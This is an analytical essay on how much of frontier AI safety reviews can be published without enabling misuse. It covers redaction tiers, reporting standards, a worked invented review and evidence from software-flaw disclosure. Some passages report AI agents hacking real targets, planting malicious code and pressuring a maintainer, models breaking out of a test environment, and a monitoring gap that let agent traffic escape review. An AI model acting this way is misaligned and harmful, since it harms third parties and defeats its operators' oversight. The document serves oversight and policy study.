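# How much of a frontier AI safety review can be made public without enabling misuse

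## What a safety review contains and who gets to read it

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, that builds the most capable general AI models of the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. These companies, and the outsiders they give access to, examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it might act against its operators' wishes, and whether its safeguards would hold. A safety review is any structured examination of this kind, whether of the models, the safeguards or the developer's conduct.

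The public needs a safety review's findings to judge the developer, but some of the details behind those findings could help someone cause harm. A review therefore often has two versions, a full one for authorised readers and a public one with some details removed.

### Four kinds of review

A developer's risk report explains how dangerous the developer thinks its systems are, and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is more than a hundred pages long and covers four dangers: sabotage by the models, automated research, the making of known chemical or biological weapons, and the making of novel ones. For each, the company describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. Anthropic also publishes a system card with every new model, which assesses that model's capabilities, whereas the risk report covers the whole company,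 including models that only its staff use and the security around them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, judges that such reports add transparency but largely rely on self-reporting.

Outside evaluations are carried out by an organisation other than the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, expects such assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise. Some evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests models for biological dangers before their release. Other evaluations cover several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed the risk that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator can also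 review a developer's own report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, and later published an updated review with an appendix on how the two versions differed.

Most evaluators have worked remotely, sending questions to a model. In an embedded assessment, they get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more.

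Governments also run tests. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on August 4, 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to hack real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) described the worst case in a letter to Anthropic, in which an agent reportedly tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer.

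After something has gone wrong, incident investigators try to find out what a model did, who noticed, and when. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 on one such investigation, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What the full version holds

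The conclusions are the shortest part of a safety review. They cover how high the risk is, how sure the reviewers are, and what the developer should change. In February, Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". The review also contains the test scores that support the conclusions and a description of the methods, without which the scores mean little. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three break-ins by its models, Casar (2026) wrote a second letter to ask again which models, what period and which types of test those runs covered.

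A safety review also contains transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, sometimes with its intermediate reasoning. It also describes the weaknesses that the reviewers found. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable (a setting on the machine where a program runs) made an agent's traffic look like something else, so monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls completely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug in less than a day.

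A full version may also record how staff and managers behave. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators read board minutes and incident logs, sit in on meetings and follow internal message channels, partly to check whether the company makes decisions the way its written procedures require. Employees may tell a visiting evaluator about worries they have never raised with their managers.

Some parts of a safety review are more dangerous to publish than others, and some matter more to the public. Outsiders badly need to know about an unrepaired weakness, but an attacker could use it. An account of a manager who ignored a warning would matter just as much to the public and be of no use to an attacker.

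### The comparison with intelligence oversight

Legislatures faced this difficulty decades earlier with intelligence agencies. An oversight body is a committee, inspector or court that can see an agency's secrets and has a duty to examine its conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* reports that the US Congress long trusted the agencies to more or less regulate themselves, under two subcommittees that many thought were too close to them to be objective. That trust ended after the press reported in 1974 on domestic spying on the movement against the Vietnam War. Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike each led an investigation in 1975. The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

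In 1978, an order by President Carter required the intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". A statute soon after did the same, and also required the agencies to report illegal activities and significant failures. In 1989, after the Iran-Contra scandal, Congress gave the Central Intelligence Agency an independent inspector general, who reports to the committees twice a year. People still disagree about whether this arrangement works. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

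Reviews of intelligence agencies are a fair comparison for AI safety reviews on questions of publication. In both fields, a few people read secret material and report on it to a public that cannot see it. The organisation under review knows more than its reviewers and usually has a say in what they publish. The same documents contain both dangerous and embarrassing information. Intelligence agencies also have a long record of releasing reports with heavy cuts and later with lighter ones, so anyone can compare the versions and see what was first removed. AI reviews are too new to have much of a record like this.

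The comparison with intelligence agencies fails in other respects. An AI company has commercial secrets, and a competitor who learns how it trains its models can cost it money without wishing anyone harm. The company can also often refuse a review. The law requires an intelligence agency to give its oversight committees information, while embedded assessments and many other AI reviews depend on the company's consent, although lawmakers in California, Illinois and the European Union have begun to limit that choice. Charnock and colleagues fear that voluntary reviews expose the well-intentioned companies that agree to them and shield the ones that refuse.

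Unlike a state, a company cannot classify documents, so it protects its secrets with contracts and trade-secret law. It also has no standing duty to answer elected representatives. When Casar asked Anthropic in August 2026 for the logs of its three incidents, the company replied without them, and Casar's recourse was to send the second letter. The intelligence record is therefore a better guide to how redactions go wrong than to how an examiner gains access. A legislature can impose a publication rule on an agency, but the same rule may end an AI review that depends on the company's voluntary participation.

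### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels, and assume that the developer itself receives the complete findings in every case.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public does not even learn that a review took place. This keeps vulnerabilities and trade secrets private and may make companies more willing to give evaluators access. The developer can still fix the problems found, but outsiders cannot press for fixes. At the next level, the evaluator discloses that a review took place and gives the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. This adds a little accountability but creates a risk that readers will take participation alone as evidence of good practice.

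A summary report gives the review's scope, main findings and recommendations, along with the evaluators' access and the limits of their work, but it includes little of the evidence. Evaluators and developers can easily disagree about what to include. For example, a company might push to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it revealed an important weakness. A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings with their evidence, open questions and possibly the contract terms that constrained the evaluators, so readers can tell which conclusions are well supported and which are tentative. It takes longer to prepare and approve, and more of its contents could reveal a flaw or a proprietary method.

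Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. They also point out that a contract can override the chosen level of disclosure. Under an exit clause, the developer can block the findings, so the public learns only that a review happened.

The four levels rank reports by how much they contain, which is not quite the same as how much a reader can check. A two-page summary that names the systems the evaluators asked for and did not get could be more useful than fifty pages without that information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* focuses more on what a reader can check. The institute wants maximum transparency by default, with enough information for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. Britain's AI Security Institute, in a summary of the Canadian piece, noted its exception for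 "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state their aims and methods but hold back sensitive details such as chemical or biological hazards.

### The circles of readers

Secret and public are the two ends of a scale, with several circles of readers between them. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has finer divisions. The version of July 2026 provides for these readers of a risk report:

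| Readers | What they receive |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final report without cuts |
| All staff with regular clearance | A report with minimal cuts |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside management | The report, the executives' decisions on it and the internal feedback |
| External reviewers, when Anthropic engages them | Everything except what legal prohibitions, or the protection of its legal rights, oblige Anthropic to remove |
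| The public | A redacted version that discloses each cut, if possible with a brief reason |

None of these readers is a government body. In exceptional cases, Charnock and colleagues would let an evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a relevant authority if the company had not resolved the evaluator's serious concern.

People with greater access to a review can check whether the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic expects some of its 200 or more fully informed employees to object if it does, and wants external reviewers to comment on whether the cuts are reasonable. Employees depend on the company for their income, while its rules bar reviewers from having a financial interest in it. But the policy guarantees a full external review only when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the cuts leave public readers unable to assess the conclusions. The trust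 may request a review in other cases. The commentator Zvi (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should next time.

### Two errors and several reasons for secrecy

Whoever redacts a safety review can publish something that helps an attacker or withhold something that shows a failure. If METR had published the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring before it was fixed, anyone with some access to the company's systems could have used it to hide an agent's activity. Casar suspected Anthropic of withholding evidence of a failure. When the company said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the three incidents, Casar replied that nobody outside could evaluate this without the logs, which the company had withheld. The logs may well support Anthropic's claim. Developers do sometimes publish their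 own failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company itself disclosed that eleven-month lapse in its August report.

A harmful passage cannot be recalled once it is published, and the damage may be obvious if an attacker uses it. A wrongly withheld passage can still be released years later, but until then outsiders may not know what to ask for. Developers also have an incentive to withhold, because they share the blame for a disclosure that helps an attacker but avoid trouble by staying silent about their own failures. A cautious developer and a self-serving one will therefore often withhold the same passages.

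Preventing misuse is only one reason to redact a safety review. Anthropic's policy lists four reasons (public safety, intellectual property, legal obligations and personal privacy) and allows for others. In an earlier report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguished text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk" from commercially sensitive text whose release would benefit the public too little to justify the loss.

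Trade secrets include training methods, model size and cost. They interest competitors more than attackers, though Charnock and colleagues note that some knowledge of a developer's internal workings could help both. Legal reasons for withholding information include contracts, export rules and the risk of lawsuits. A US federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a company aware of the case may hesitate to share frank documents with an evaluator, let alone publish them. An editor can often protect a person's privacy by removing their name.

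Evaluators have their own reason for secrecy, which is to keep their tests valid. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. This justifies keeping the questions secret while the test is in use, but not withholding the score.

Anthropic does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, and Charnock and colleagues say a cut should never conceal a finding merely because it is unfavourable. An embarrassing passage can still be cut on a legitimate ground, and a reader who sees only the gap cannot tell which motive led to the cut. Misuse is the most serious ground because the harm would fall on people who had no part in the review. Reviewers can also test for it without judging anyone's motives, by asking whether the passage would make a harmful act easier, cheaper or more likely to succeed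 than publicly available information already does.

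## Which details in a review would help an attacker

Most sentences in a safety review would not help an attacker. The exceptions, called misuse-enabling details, help in different ways. A laboratory protocol gives instructions that will work as well in ten years as they do today. A description of an unrepaired software flaw is useful against one particular system, and only until someone fixes the flaw. A remark that a model did unexpectedly well at one kind of task contains no instructions, but an attacker might learn from it where to look. Biosecurity specialists call this an attention hazard.

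### Weapons knowledge and test material

A threat model describes who might attack, by what route, and at which points an AI model would help. Readers need the outline to judge whether a test measures anything relevant, but a threat model that covers every step for a particular pathogen or chemical is close to an attack plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gives credit for published risk models "with potentially dangerous information redacted". One company got 10% on that item because its policy referred to threat modelling but set out no causal pathway. A company can therefore publish too little of a threat model even when the full version should stay secret.

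Test material can be especially useful to an attacker, because evaluators may need questions with correct, detailed answers about making weapons to find out whether a model knows how to make one. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to keep such question sets private and describe how they built and validated them, possibly with synthetic examples. It also recommends withholding many harmless questions to keep tests valid. Withholding only a small share does little to protect a test, since a developer can use the released questions to generate similar ones. Evaluators who withhold questions to keep a test valid should say so rather than cite public safety.

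### Ways past safeguards, open flaws and blind spots

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. It is probably the detail in a review that an attacker could use most directly, since trying it takes only an account with the model. Evaluators with deep access learn more than single jailbreaks. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that people who can train a model further, or inspect the classifiers that filter its answers, find out which bypass strategies work and where the classifiers are weak. If that knowledge leaked, it would help attackers.

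Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, extra tools or further training. Evaluators need it because weak elicitation underestimates how dangerous a model is, but attackers can use the same techniques. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, is wary of even government AI safety institutes sharing detailed methods with each other, in case they leak.

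Flaws in a developer's own software matter mainly because an attacker could use them to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's filters. Thurnherr would not share detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies among the institutes in the international network, because they could reveal weaknesses and make theft more likely, but thinks less detailed reports might be acceptable. The danger drops sharply once the company fixes the flaw, unless others run the same software.

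Knowing about a gap in monitoring, such as the one METR found at Anthropic, helps a narrower group of attackers: employees, intruders already inside, or conceivably an AI agent working against its operators. Public text is hard to keep out of training sets, so a description of the gap could reach the models being monitored, though it is unclear how much that matters in practice. An evaluator can usually describe a gap without saying where it is. A sentence such as "for some months no monitor read one class of agent activity" shows how serious the lapse was but gives an attacker almost no useful information.

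### Model reasoning, scores and conclusions

A model's intermediate reasoning can contain dangerous material even when its final answer is a refusal, so an evaluator cannot clear a transcript by reading only the answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of such failures, has a usable rule for excerpts. It removes procedural details, materials, bypass steps and evasion strategies, but keeps the model's identity, the type of failure and enough context to show where the reasoning and the answer diverged. Reasoning in which a model plans to mislead its operators will often need no cuts to prevent misuse.

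A score doesn't describe a method, but Thurnherr worries that leaked results could still steer a malicious actor towards research they would otherwise have ignored, and that a high risk estimate might give attackers a reason to steal the model. This is more plausible when the results are more detailed. An overall mark on a biology test reveals very little, but separate marks for each stage of making a weapon would show which stages an attacker could hand over to the model.

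Conclusions are the safest part of a review to publish. Nobody gains a new ability from reading that the risk is high, that the safeguards are too weak, or that the company released the model before its testers had finished. The exception is a conclusion that is itself a dangerous discovery, such as confirmation that a new kind of weapon would work.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* sorts eighteen kinds of information from biological evaluations into public, trusted and private tiers. The trusted tier is for government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. The private tier is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where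 appropriate, government agencies. Eight of the eighteen kinds may change tier depending on the evaluation's result.

| Tier | Item | Star | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | | State it clearly, without hazardous parts of the threat model |
| Public | Scientific domain | | Name the field, and the sub-field only in general terms |
| Public | High-level evaluation methods | | Describe the type of study; for a benchmark, add one sample question, redacted if necessary |
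| Public | Methods of public benchmarks | | Report them in full |
| Public | Participant profile | | Give people's training in biology and experience with the AI |
| Public | Models tested | Yes | Name them, without drawing attention to a badly protected one |
| Public | Task examples | Yes | Publish harmless ones and move hazardous ones to the other tiers |
| Public | Analysis methodology | Yes | Explain the calculations, but move details of misuse-relevant capabilities to the trusted tier |
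| Public | Key high-level findings | Yes | Give accuracy and risk levels, before and after safeguards |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | | Report them in full |
| Public | Study limitations | | Admit bias, weak statistics and doubts about generalising |
| Trusted | Fully specified threat models | Yes | Share less as the threat gets graver |
| Trusted | In-depth evaluation methods | | Share research designs and sensitive or proprietary material |
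| Trusted | Detailed analysis and interpretation | Yes | Publish some of it in general terms if the result allows |
| Trusted | High-level model enhancements | Yes | Share how testers raised the model's performance |
| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities | Yes | Share more widely after a repair, or after a set time such as 12 months |
| Private | Training data | | Keep private the data that improved a model's biology scores |
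| Private | Private datasets | | Give them only to developers, evaluators or security officials who need them |

More depends on the result than the stars show. In footnotes, the Forum also allows evaluators to be vague about the sub-field and the participants' details, neither of which has a star, if the findings are bad. The brief is inconsistent about naming vulnerable models. One passage favours naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. Another advises against naming any model with a weakness that could significantly raise biological risk.

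Experts also disagreed about whether to publish model enhancements, the Forum's term for elicitation techniques. Many wanted them in the public tier, and the Forum suggests that evaluators might publish the hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. Some experts want more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model does cross a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense as a defence against attackers, but the public would then see the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

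By default, information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The tiers cover only biology and do not classify details about a monitoring lapse or a manager's decision. The Frontier Model Forum called the tiers preliminary, and its *Publications* page listed no revised version among its briefs up to July 31, 2026.

### What STREAM asks evaluators to publish

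*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a reporting standard based on what a reader needs. It draws on consultation with 23 experts and sets out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. An assessor gives the report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The assessor scores only the reporting, so a report that honestly describes a bad test can get full marks.

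The criteria come in six groups:

- **Threat:** the type of attacker, the route and the capability of concern, the scores that would rule that capability in or out, and one sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or another model did the marking.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, and how the evaluators drew out its abilities.
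- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, the statistical uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, the time the safety team had before release, and any notable disagreements.

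Very little on this list would help an attacker. The sample question might, so McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact one. Their invented example replaces the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps with blanks, but a reader can still see what kind of task it was. The blanks show how many steps are missing and roughly how many words they took up, and a note gives the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

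Other sensitive details can be shared privately with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, instead of being published. McCaslin and colleagues do not mark an evaluator down for omitting a detail if the report confirms that the party received that specific information and the party vouches for the point at issue. Such details include how to acquire weapons or carry out critical parts of an attack, little-known facts about particular pathogens, and methods of defeating safeguards. This requires outsiders willing to do the checking, who may be scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. That study was a small pilot with a single coder, and it covered research papers, not company reports.

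Despite their different starting points, STREAM and the Forum's tiers would both make scores, limitations and a redacted sample question public. They differ mainly on elicitation. STREAM calls for at least a public list of the methods used for each test, while the Forum would share most elicitation details only with trusted readers.

Companies have left out much information that neither scheme treats as dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison were not met by any of the reports. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Security concerns might partly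 explain the first two omissions.

The risk of helping an attacker cannot explain some of the other omissions. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's designers ran their harder version, which requires every correct answer, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. The single-answer format had hidden an improvement, and explaining how it might affect the scores would not have helped an attacker. Google's report likewise left out the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. These are old models, and the three researchers had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

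### Scores before and after safeguards

Evaluators can test both a version of a model that refuses nothing and the version that customers get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both scores. The score before safeguards estimates what an attacker could get from the model by jailbreaking it, training away its refusals, or stealing its weights. The score after safeguards estimates what an attacker could get while the safeguards are in place. Readers need both because a low score after safeguards could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and declines to share it.

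Whether a model is safe to release depends on both its dangerous abilities and the strength of its refusals. A model with no dangerous abilities and weak refusals may be safe to release today, but its weak refusals are a sign that the company's safeguards will not be ready for a more capable successor. If a model has dangerous abilities and strong refusals, it may be safe to run on the company's own servers, but releasing its weights would be unsafe because anyone could then remove the refusals.

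Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024, all long since surpassed. They tested chemical knowledge with questions derived from a public set, and measured how often each model complied with 39 requests that a filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o knew about equally much, with 70 to 75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but had only 55% accuracy, so jailbreaking it would have helped an attacker less. With so few requests, the compliance rates are rough. A safeguarded model can also score higher than a version trained not to refuse. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which this happened on two tests, and suspect that training a model to stop refusing can damage its performance.

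Neither score seems very dangerous to publish. Once a model is released, attackers can learn most of what the score after safeguards would show them by trying the model themselves. Outsiders cannot easily measure the score before safeguards, so publishing it would help attackers see which model is most worth jailbreaking or stealing. But they would not learn how to do either, and they can get a similar hint from ordinary biology benchmarks. If a company still worries about publishing the exact score, Bowen and colleagues would let it publish only whether the model crossed a set threshold. A government institute would get the full results and write a public summary. The drawback of reporting this way is that readers cannot see a model getting close to the threshold.

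### Three tests for a passage

The Forum's tiers and STREAM both sort information by category, which can be too coarse because two sentences from the same transcript may reveal completely different things. Three questions can be applied to individual passages instead.

One test is whether a passage would get an attacker further or faster than public sources would. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) calls this counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. The answer depends on the attacker. A state with its own researchers may already have what a novice lacks, and in many of the biological scenarios the worry is that AI will help the novice. Even when a fact is already online, an expert might need a month to find and recognise it, and a report that prints it saves the attacker that month.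 Publication can also help defenders, and a warning that lets five other companies fix the same flaw may be worth a small risk. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends weighing how much information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

If someone can fix a weakness, the passage describing it needs to be delayed until then, not permanently cut. Some weaknesses can't be fixed, because nobody can change a fact about a pathogen or recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A jailbreak may also keep working on other companies' models after one company has fixed it.

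A report can usually state its conclusion without the secret material, which it replaces with an in-text summary (a sentence in general terms). When it cannot, the cut is a material redaction, because it removes something a reader would need in order to judge the conclusion. The report should then say so, and an outsider who has seen the removed passage should confirm that it supports the evaluators' conclusion.

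Cutting a detail on grounds of misuse is justified only if the answer to the question about public sources is yes. The answers to the other two questions determine how long the detail is withheld and what readers get in its place.

### An invented review

Suppose that an evaluator examines a new model at a made-up company and reports eight findings.

| Finding | Helps beyond public sources? | Still open? | Conclusion clear without it? | Treatment |
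|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A complete threat model for a novice seeking a known pathogen | Yes | Beyond repair | Yes | Reword: give the type of attacker and the kind of help, without the agent or the steps |
| 2. A route to a weapon that the model proposed and that experts had not seen in public | Yes | Beyond repair | No | Withhold, and disclose that a withheld finding raised the risk rating |
| 3. A jailbreak that two testers found in nine hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reword: give the hours and the success rate, without the method |
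| 4. A server flaw that could let an intruder reach the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delay the technical account until the repair |
| 5. A gap of five months in which no monitor read one class of agent activity | No longer | No | No | Publish, with dates and cause |
| 6. A private set of 240 questions on laboratory work | Some of them | Beyond repair | Yes | Withhold the set; publish one redacted sample, the format and who wrote it |
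| 7. Reasoning in which the model works through a dangerous request, then refuses in its answer | In part | Yes | Yes | Reword: cut the chemistry and keep the course of the failure |
| 8. Scores of 72% before safeguards and 4% after, against 60% for experts, and advice to postpone the release | No | Yes | No | Publish |

Finding 2 is the hardest to publish, because even a general description might point an attacker in the right direction. The public version could say only that one undescribed finding raised the assessed biological risk from medium to high, and that a government institute has read it and agrees. A sceptical reader would have to take both statements on trust, but the tests offer no better option.

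The treatment of the jailbreak in finding 3 discloses more than the Forum's tiers allow. Under those tiers, even the news that some model can be exploited should go only to trusted readers, and only if it reveals neither the model nor the method. There is a good case for publishing more. Jailbreaks have persistently succeeded across different models, as Bowen and colleagues note, so an attacker learns little from hearing that another one exists. The public learns that the reassuring 4% in finding 8 would not hold against two people working for nine hours. The nine-hour figure may encourage someone to try, which is a real risk but probably a small one. The method should stay secret as long as it works on any widely used model.

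The delay in publishing the server flaw in finding 4 needs an end date, because otherwise a company could keep the finding unpublished by not repairing the flaw. The Forum's suggestion of a set period, such as 12 months, only partly solves this, since the technical details would help an intruder just as much after 12 months if the flaw were still open. The evaluator could disclose immediately that it had reported a serious security flaw, and when. If the deadline passed without a repair, the evaluator could publish that fact and continue to withhold the details.

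Finding 5 is embarrassing and finding 8 more so, particularly if the company released the model anyway. Neither would help an attacker, so the company would need a reason other than misuse to cut them, such as a trade secret. The public version discloses that all eight findings exist, including the two that the evaluator withholds.

### Harmless facts that add up

The three tests judge passages one at a time, which exposes them to an old objection from national security law called the mosaic theory. The legal scholar David Pozen, whose 2005 article is the subject of freegovinfo.info's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: items of little or no use separately can become significant in combination. In the invented review, the reworded threat model might mention the kind of laboratory work at which novices usually fail. A breakdown of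 the scores might show that the model is strongest at that work, and the excerpt of its reasoning might show what sort of request gets it started. Each passage could pass the tests, but together they would suggest what to ask the model for.

Repeating information that is already public can also do harm. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately leaves citations out of one paragraph, on the grounds that every link to an already public hazard makes dangerous technical details a little easier to find. AI has probably strengthened this objection, since a model that can read thousands of documents makes it easier to combine scattered details.

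Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world. But people usually offer it as an argument for withholding information. Any sentence might be harmful when combined with other information, so a redactor who relies on the theory alone could withhold everything, and nobody could prove them wrong. Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid but objects that US agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways. In *Khadr v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), the government argued before Canada's Federal Court that a judge could not assess the damage from disclosure by looking at each item in isolation. The judge granted that the idea had some logical appeal but was troubled by where it would lead if carried to its extreme.

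Anyone who wants to cut a passage that is harmless on its own because of what it might combine with should have to tell someone with access to the full version what the other pieces are and what harmful step they would make possible. Removing one piece will often be enough to prevent that step. In the invented review, the evaluator could drop the breakdown of scores and keep the totals.

The evaluator should also check the finished public version as a whole. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants decisions about sharing to follow an analysis of what readers could infer, and an evaluator can run that analysis as an experiment. People who have never seen the full version would try to reconstruct what is missing from the public one, using the company's earlier publications and a capable AI model, since an attacker would have all of these. If they succeed, the redactor can see from their notes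 which passages to cut, but if they fail, the redactor needs a more specific reason to cut anything further.

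## How much misuse has followed publication

No study measures how much misuse published AI safety reviews have caused. Redactors have to guess what an attacker would do with a passage, and they rarely learn whether they guessed right. The closest evidence comes from other fields where dangerous information was published and people could observe the results. It is strongest for software flaws, because security companies can count attacks on millions of machines before and after a disclosure. For biology, nuclear weapons and intelligence, there are only single cases, and even if the feared harm occurred, it would often be hard to trace to a document.

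### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that the public does not yet know about. Bilge and Dumitras made the main measurement of how disclosure affects such attacks in 2012, and they describe their method in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). They used records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners shared data with the antivirus company Symantec. Starting from a list of publicly known flaws, they identified malicious files that exploited each one and searched the download records for the earliest appearance of those files. They counted a flaw as used in a zero-day attack if one of its files appeared before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

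Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average and mostly stayed small, with 15 of the 18 flaws each used against fewer than 1,000 computers in the sample. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Attackers also began exploiting other flaws from those years after they were disclosed, and 42% of these newly exploited flaws came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

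The factor of 100,000 is the top of the range, and it counts variants of malicious files, not computers taken over. Some variants were probably repackaged copies, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that copying explains the whole rise. After disclosure, antivirus companies knew what to look for, so each attack was less likely to succeed than before. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws before disclosure, so the rise may not be a good guide to what happens when only a friendly researcher knows about a flaw.

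Full disclosure is the practice of publishing a software flaw even before a patch exists. Most people in the old debate over it accept that it increases attacks, and its supporters count on those attacks to make software companies patch faster. Early disclosure also lowers the price of a secret flaw, and some buyers pay in instalments that stop when a patch appears. Bilge and Dumitras did not settle whether faster patching is worth the extra attacks. Answering that would require data on how quickly people install patches.

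Attackers have become much faster since then. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the mean time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report on computer break-ins, estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins a week before the patch on average. This weakens the case for blaming publication, since attackers who exploit a flaw before the patch usually do not need the announcement that comes with it.

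These averages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, from the security company Rapid7, counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but only 0.8% of the number disclosed. The median time from publication to a place on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. The median time to patch was 32 days and has since increased, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, which summarises a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Attackers are therefore unlikely to exploit any given published flaw, but if they do, they will probably start weeks before many owners have patched it.

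### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, discovered two flaws in PHP that could let a stranger take over a server. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, planned to release fixes on October 21. Large web hosts were to get them earlier, under an embargo.

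The flaws did not stay entirely secret. On October 17 someone tried to use them against one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Nobody knows whether the attacker had stolen the details or found the flaws independently. On October 20 a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News posted some of the information. French public bodies, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that hundreds of sites were shut down in this way.

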